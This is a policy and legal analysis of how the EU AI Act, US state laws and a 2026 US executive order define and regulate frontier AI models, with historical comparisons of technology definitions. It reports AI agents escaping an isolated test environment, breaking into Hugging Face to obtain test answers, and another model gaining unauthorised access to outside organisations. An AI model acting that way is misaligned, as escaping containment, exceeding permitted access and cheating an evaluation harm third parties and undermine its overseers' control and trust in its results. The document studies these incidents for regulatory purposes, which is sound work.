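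This reading stays closer to the Act's articles. Pistillo's argument depends on a recital, and recitals cannot override articles. Pistillo's best answer is that recital 97 doesn't contradict the articles, because it only explains when a provider has placed a model on the market. The guidelines support coverage in at least some cases, but a company could still challenge them in court.

Pistillo's route works only if someone in the EU uses the system, which leaves a further gap. If a Californian company runs a model only in California and sends the results to its European staff, the Act can still apply through a provision on output "used in the Union", but that provision refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models.

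The definitions themselves are the main obstacle to regulating internal use. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by explicitly requiring large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. It defines a frontier model by training compute rather than release, so California doesn't have to show that a model is on any market.

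The duty is modest, and the law's reports on new models are still tied to deployment. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a LawAI commentary, Arnold and Llerena (2026) also criticise some state laws for restricting how agencies can share what they learn from companies' assessments of internal use. They think the federal government would often be better placed to act on that information.

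### Agents as models and systems

An AI agent takes in information from its environment and acts on it, for example by running a program or sending an email. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says in its published answers that none is needed, because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and, since it usually has an interface, also be an AI system. The rules for both models and systems then apply. The Commission says it can't be more precise than "typically" because people use "agent" for quite different things, and it calls its views "only preliminary".

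The wording fits agents well. Article 3(1) defines AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy" and producing outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent makes such a decision when it deletes a file or books a flight.

But a system can be covered by a definition and still be subject to few duties, because these depend mostly on its intended use. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, although the resulting duties don't start until December 2027. An agent that writes software is usually not high-risk, so its provider mainly has to follow the transparency rules and the bans on practices such as harmful manipulation. The stricter safety duties come from the rules for the underlying model, and whether those apply depends on whether the model is on the market.

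### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena, the company had been testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access.

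The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. They escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without being told to. According to OpenAI's later technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem that month. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

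#### Was it a "serious incident"?

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that directly or indirectly causes any of four kinds of harm. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms in this definition vague or undefined.

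The Commission has drafted guidance on a parallel reporting duty for high-risk systems. It isn't written for general-purpose models, but it shows how the Commission reads the same definition. "Unexpected behaviors" can count as an incident or malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. For damage to property, Taylor Wessing (2025) report that the draft considers how significant the property is and whether the damage is permanent. Applied to the Hugging Face breach, the definition gives mixed results:

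| Part of the definition | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| An incident or malfunctioning | Yes, since the agents behaved in a way OpenAI had not intended |
| Of an AI system | Probably, since an agent combines a model with other software |
| Death or serious harm to health | No sign of either |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Doubtful, since Hugging Face may not be critical infrastructure and the disruption would have to be irreversible |
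| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possible, for example if the agents obtained personal data unlawfully |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful, since the financial damage seems to have been limited |

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office. It had also signed the Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The Act's list of harms does not mention such breaches, so a provider that has not signed the Code can more easily argue that it need not report one.

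A more basic problem is that Article 55 regulates providers of models, while Article 3(49) refers only to incidents involving AI systems. The difference hardly matters when one company builds both, as OpenAI did here. But if another company's agent runs on an OpenAI model and causes harm, the definition leaves unclear how much the model must have contributed before OpenAI has to report. The Commission clearly expects some reports, since it has published a template for serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, but the template can't settle what the definition means.

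The definition also requires that harm has already happened. Suppose OpenAI had stopped its agents after they reached the internet but before they entered Hugging Face. None of the four harms would have occurred, so OpenAI would have had no duty to report a serious incident, although regulators would have learned almost as much from the escape. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to serious harm a "serious AI hazard", but Article 55(1)(c) has no equivalent.

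#### The same question under the state laws

Arnold and Llerena make a similar objection to the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm of a sort that didn't occur at Hugging Face. The remaining kind, a model deceiving its developer, has several conditions, and they check the breach against each:

- The agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means, and it was not publicly known whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
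- The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI's evaluation was meant to measure hacking skills on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the breach injured nobody and was far from the scale of damage the laws describe.

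Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach under any of the three laws. More broadly, they object that a company must know a great deal about an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report, even though the purpose of reporting is to uncover those facts. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or show that safety measures have failed. The Hugging Face breach would easily qualify. This rule would lead to many more minor reports, which they consider acceptable as long as each report takes little work.

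### The research exemption meets its first case

Reporting is not the only duty at issue, because an agent's escape from a test also suggests failures in risk assessment and security. The Commission already had its enforcement powers when it pursued the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as Constantin recounts. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the Office's requests to leading providers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how models are used.

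Lawyers have questioned whether the AI Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing. The Act exempts research and testing only before a model reaches the EU market. That exemption is easiest to invoke for OpenAI's unreleased model and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, if Sol was already on the EU market in July. The Commission would have a harder case if a future escape involved only an unreleased model.

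The exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real-world conditions". OpenAI had planned an isolated test, so it would be odd to say that the company was testing its models on Hugging Face. But it would be just as odd to give a test that ended in a break-in at another company the same protection as one that stayed in the laboratory. The drafters seem to have assumed that a company decides whether a test takes place in the real world.

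If the exemption covered every test of a model's hacking skills, it would also be in tension with Article 55, which requires adversarial testing, since such tests are an obvious way to comply. Providers would have a legal duty to look for dangerous abilities but no duty under the same law to do it safely. One answer is that a provider preparing a model for the EU market must manage its risks throughout development, as the Code already asks of signatories. That would not cover a research model that the company never intends to release.

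By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it opens proceedings over internal research, it will have to explain how duties that depend on a model being placed on the market apply there, and the companies will be able to contest that explanation in court.

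## Would later or looser definitions have worked better?

Legislators tied the AI Act's duties to placing a model on the market, mostly thinking of models that companies would sell to the public. Within three years, the Commission had to explain how the same words apply to a model that never left its developer's computers. Perhaps legislators should have waited until they knew more about AI, or chosen looser words.

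The standard argument against waiting is Collingridge's dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily control it but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built industries and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He noted that a British royal commission in the early days of motoring thought the worst problem with cars was the dust from untarred roads.

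Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can notice early and correct easily. On this view, when lawmakers adopt a legal definition matters less than how hard it is to correct.

Waiting helped the AI Act once. If Parliament and the Council had quickly adopted the Commission's proposal of April 2021, the law would have had no category for the models behind ChatGPT. But they settled the wording of "systemic risk" in the last days of the negotiations, so the extra time did little to improve that definition. Older technology laws better show what happens when drafters choose narrower or looser words.

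### Describing the product that legislators expect

In 1992 the US Congress expected digital audio tape recorders to become a standard household appliance. Record companies and manufacturers had argued for years over whether people could legally copy music at home. The Audio Home Recording Act let people make copies but added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that the law regulated these recorders in great detail.

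Few households ever bought one. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia brought out the Rio, an early MP3 player that took songs from a computer's hard drive. The Act covered only devices that could copy a "digital musical recording", and its definition of that term excluded recordings on any object that also stores computer programs, such as a hard drive. When the record companies' trade association sued, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the Act did not apply to the Rio. The judges recognised that manufacturers could now escape the Act by passing music through a computer. They said this would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but they thought the wording left them no choice.

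LawAI's article treats the case as a complete failure of the law's purpose, but the court thought Congress had exempted computers deliberately. It also thought the Rio fitted the Act's main aim of letting people copy music for their own use. The exemption may therefore have been part of the bargain. Congress did not foresee that people would keep their music on computers. Waiting six more years would have made that clear, but the dispute over home copying would have continued in the meantime.

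A narrow term can also give someone an advantage they will want to keep. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a circuit, so they were arguably never in orbit. At first, American early-warning systems could not detect them. The Soviets did not agree to a ban that named such missiles until 1979, after the United States had improved its warning systems and the missiles had lost much of their value.

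### Broad wording

Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011. The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates to drive itself" without a person's active intervention. It defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to enable a machine to "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings".

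Commentators soon noticed that many ordinary new cars seemed to meet Nevada's definition. Emergency braking briefly controls the car without the driver, so a car with it might have had to meet the rules for fully driverless vehicles. Nevada's legislature repealed the law and passed a more detailed one. The new definition, from 2013, excludes emergency braking, parking assistance, lane keeping and similar aids unless they let the car drive without anyone controlling or monitoring it.

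The first definition may also have been too narrow. It mentioned satellite positioning, which a driverless car could in principle do without. Automatic braking doesn't need it either, so a court might have ruled that the definition didn't cover some driver aids. But carmakers could hardly count on such a ruling, and the definition was easy to fix because few companies had yet organised their business around it.

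Broad wording worked better in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. One section bans distributing any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed mainly to break the encryption on copyrighted works. Howard Coble, a congressman who helped write the law, said the drafters had aimed it at "black boxes", physical devices like those used to unscramble cable television. Such boxes never became common because pirates used free software instead. Courts applied the ban to the software and to links to websites that offered it.

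*The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts this as another failure, because Congress had not meant to restrict computer code, which courts had treated as a form of speech. That objection is serious, but the wording covered the tools that pirates actually used. A law limited to black boxes would not have covered them, much as the Audio Home Recording Act did not cover the Rio.

The wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act did more harm. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed one's authorised access. Taken literally, this could cover someone who shares a password with a spouse or checks social media at work against the employer's policy. Prosecutors did charge people for breaking a website's terms of service or misusing an employer's network. Congress introduced the current wording in 1996, when computers were already familiar, so waiting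 for the technology to mature did not prevent the mistake. The Supreme Court did not adopt a narrower reading of exceeding authorised access until 2021.

### A number that officials keep raising

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of powerful computers that other countries could use to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a "supercomputer" by the number of theoretical operations the machine could perform each second, and kept raising the limit:

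| Year | Limit, in millions of theoretical operations per second |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The total increase was

85,000 ÷ 195 ≈ 436

This is close to doubling every year for nine years. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold that kept pace with the largest models would have to rise by the same factor of 436 in less than four years.

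According to LawAI's article, the early limits worked well and officials were willing to change them. But in the late 1990s people learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters that could outperform most supercomputers. Anyone who could buy enough unrestricted machines could then exceed whatever limit the government set. Raising the limit saved American companies some sales, but it could not solve this problem, because the rule applied to each computer separately.

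The government nevertheless kept the measure until 2006, when it switched to another numerical threshold, set in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. By then, officials had spent almost seven years adjusting the old measure, which no longer had much to do with national security.

Distillation and longer reasoning could undermine the EU's 10^25 threshold, much as clusters undermined the export limits, even if the Commission updated the number every year.

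### A general standard

Some laws hardly use a proxy at all. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, makes contracts and combinations "in restraint of trade" illegal and leaves the phrase undefined. Almost any contract restrains trade in some way. For example, a baker who promises all of Monday's bread to one café cannot sell it to another. The Supreme Court therefore ruled in *Standard Oil* (1911) that the Act bans only unreasonable restraints.

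Judges have since applied the law to industries that did not exist in 1890, and in 2024 a federal court used another section of it against Google's search business. Judges can also correct earlier rulings without Congress amending the law. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that manufacturers always break the law by setting minimum resale prices, and in 2007 it decided that they sometimes may set them.

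Because the law was so flexible, companies waited 21 years for the Court to settle the basic test of reasonableness, and in 1914 Congress added more specific prohibitions. Judges could also draw on English and American case law to interpret "restraint of trade", an old legal term, whereas no court has a body of decisions on what makes a model "significantly general". Courts also usually rule after somebody has suffered harm, which is tolerable for a price-fixing cartel but much less so for a biological attack.

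The AI Act already contains some loose wording, since "significant generality" is closer to a standard than to a rule. Applying it still takes a number, but that number is now in guidelines that the Commission can write alone.

### Leaving the line to an agency

The US government went further in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown how good a model could be at finding software flaws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which depends on the term "covered frontier model" but never defines it, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out to Congress. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead sets up a procedure:

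1. Several agencies build a classified benchmark to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level above which a model counts as covered.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and codebreaking, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before passing it to "other trusted partners".
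4. The developer and the government choose these partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Trump rejected that draft hours before the planned signing because he worried it would slow American companies.

#### What the approach gains

The NSA can revise a classified threshold without a vote, a public consultation or an objection period. The agencies had only 60 days to design the whole system.

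A benchmark also measures ability directly. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls this a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 approach. A small, efficient model that can break into a bank's network could qualify, while a huge model without that ability would not. There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks might help attackers.

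But the benchmark covers only hacking, so a protein-design model such as ESM3 would fall outside it, however useful the model was to someone planning a biological attack.

#### What it loses

Developers can work out a model's training compute in advance, but not its score on a secret test. The order lets developers ask the government about models still under development, which helps those that take part. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives nobody a right to challenge them in court.

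The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no expert outside the process can catch an error. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models as a second check. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Officials would still make the final decision, and the tests could stay classified. The extra step would take time, but a second opinion seems worth the delay.

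The same article calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order lacks. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, gives a hypothetical example of the danger in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Before an election, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to the latest models and refuse it to the other.

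#### Is it voluntary?

By its own terms, the order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release. A developer can refuse to hand over its model, but Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense, points out that this choice covers only access: "You can't decline the label." Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, find no penalty for staying out, but warn that a company that does so might be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts or becoming a trusted partner.

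The Center for American Progress goes further and calls the system voluntary "in name only". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

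OpenAI may well have had Anthropic's experience in mind, although its statement proves only that the government made a request. These events took place before the agencies had finished the framework, so they are weak evidence of the definition's effect. Commerce used a separate legal power that did not depend on classifying any model as a covered frontier model. It later lifted the restrictions, which had temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

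#### Since August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. Axios could not learn what it contained or when companies would begin to use it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day White House staff went through it with invited companies. Axios reported that the government planned to give details only to participants (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), so even allied governments had to guess how it would work.

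The White House did tell major developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) notes that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was promoting American open-source AI abroad the same day. The exclusion leaves a large gap, because the best open models are not far behind the closed ones and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

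On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to many companies, which he did not name. Defense One could not confirm that any developer had yet submitted a model under the programme.

Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued after requesting records about the framework. The government then released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed the framework only "very partly". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the White House had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found that it was still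 unpublished in mid-October and could not tell which models it covered.

The secrecy may also have spread to work that used to be public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, was reportedly told to stop publishing its findings. Senator Budd's office raised those reports with the administration in a June letter (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a separate pact with the White House at the end of September. They promised independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The pact is also voluntary, and it doesn't replace the NSA's threshold.

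The strongest evidence that the government uses its influence came in December. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". When AI companies reported unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, officials asked them to pause that work. VandeHei praises this cooperation as "smart, proactive thinking", but also compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The article doesn't name the rejected models or say whether the NSA had designated them as covered, so outsiders can't judge whether the benchmark identifies the right models, or even whether it led to these decisions.

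### An early definition that lasted

Congress has also written at least one early definition that aged well. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in February 1996, protects online services from most liability for what their users post. It applies to any "interactive computer service", which the law defines as an information service, system or access software provider that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server".

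When Congress defined "interactive computer service" in Section 230 in 1996, Google didn't exist and Facebook was eight years away. Courts have still applied the definition to internet providers, search engines and social networks without much trouble. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that Facebook qualified simply because it gives many users access to its servers.

The definition lasted partly because it describes a basic feature of almost every online service. If Congress had instead listed the bulletin boards and dial-up services of 1996, the law would have become outdated, as the Audio Home Recording Act did. The drafters could also use such a broad term because it doesn't decide a case by itself. A service is protected only for information that someone else provided, so the difficult disputes have been about who created the content. The same is true of chatbots. A chatbot easily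 fits the definition of an interactive computer service, but its provider may have helped create the answer that caused the harm.

Companies' incentives were also different. Section 230 protects the companies it covers, so they want to be covered and have no reason to design a service that escapes the definition. The AI Act's definitions impose duties, so one as broad as "interactive computer service" would work poorly there unless another part of the law did more to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

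A lasting definition doesn't guarantee a good law. Politicians from both parties complain that Section 230 protects platforms too much. When Congress created an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, it did not change the definition, because the dispute was over how much protection a service should have.

### Hand-picked cases

None of this shows how often early definitions fail. The cases in LawAI's article were chosen to illustrate how rules go wrong. If legislators had written 200 early definitions of new technologies and 190 had worked well, a researcher looking for failures would still find ten, enough for an article. The definitions that worked would attract little attention, since people rarely sue over a definition that gives a clear and sensible answer. Section 230 is equally weak evidence that early definitions work well, because it is famous for having lasted.

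A better study would track every technology definition that Congress passed in a given decade and compare them with definitions on older subjects, such as land or insurance, and with definitions that legislators wrote later in a technology's life. The researcher would still have to decide what counts as failure. If only repeal counted, the Audio Home Recording Act would be a success, because it is still in force.

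The cases do support the smaller claim that how long a mistake lasted depended a good deal on who could correct it and who benefited from leaving it alone. Nevada's legislature corrected its definition within about two years, before an industry had formed around it. The Soviet Union had a reason to delay a correction, which took twelve years. Courts took decades to narrow the law on computer crime.

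### Safeguards for a definition that may age

Legislators can write a purpose clause into a law to state its aim, and the clause can also tell judges to read every other provision in light of that aim. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that even judges who normally stick closely to the wording must follow such an instruction. It recommends these clauses especially for compute thresholds, so that nobody mistakes the number for the goal. If the AI Act had named help with biological weapons as a danger that the term "general-purpose AI model" must cover, Qureshi and colleagues would have a much better case for including ESM3.

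But there is little empirical evidence that purpose clauses work. They are also hard to write when legislators want several things at once. Congress wanted to let people copy music and also wanted musicians to earn royalties, and a clause that mentioned both aims would not have helped the judges decide what to do about the Rio. Interpreting a law by its purpose also gives companies less warning of what the law covers, which matters when the fines are large.

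Scheduled reviews can reveal that a proxy has stopped working. American agencies often treat these reviews as a formality, although LawAI's article finds that reviews work better in some other countries. California's yearly review of the definition of "frontier model" has the advantage of a stated aim to test it against, but the review can only produce a recommendation.

A review has more effect when the reviewer can change what the law covers. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from the ban on circumventing digital locks, and the Librarian of Congress can then grant them. These exemptions have let people unlock phones and test software for security flaws. They expire unless someone renews them, and applicants can fail, as the AI bias researchers did in 2024. But applicants don't have to persuade Congress to amend the statute. A similar procedure for AI could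 let a regulator exempt classes of harmless models every year. Extending the law to more dangerous models would be harder to justify without legislation, because it would impose new duties.

An agency with the power to update a definition can act sooner still. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its products to stay just within the limits and kept selling them there. Commerce tightened the rule in October 2023 and waived the usual 30-day wait before it took effect. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day", though the first correction took a year.

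American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it. They can skip these steps for good cause or issue non-binding guidance instead, but each shortcut has limits, and opponents can challenge an agency that relies on it too often. The legal power to change a threshold also achieves nothing if nobody uses it, and the Commission has not changed the 10^25 threshold. Requiring the Commission to publish a decision with reasons by a set date would make inaction harder without forcing it to choose a new number. The NSA has the opposite problem, because it can change its threshold whenever it likes and nobody outside the process will know.

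Rules based on use, which Wang and colleagues prefer, avoid some of these difficulties. For example, better algorithms won't make the EU's new ban on nudification tools obsolete.

Drafters still have to describe the use well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act regulates what people do with computers, regardless of how fast the machine is, yet its wording put people at risk of liability merely for violating a website's terms. Rules about use also give a regulator little to act on while a company is training and testing a model that no customer has used. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, began the break-in during a test.
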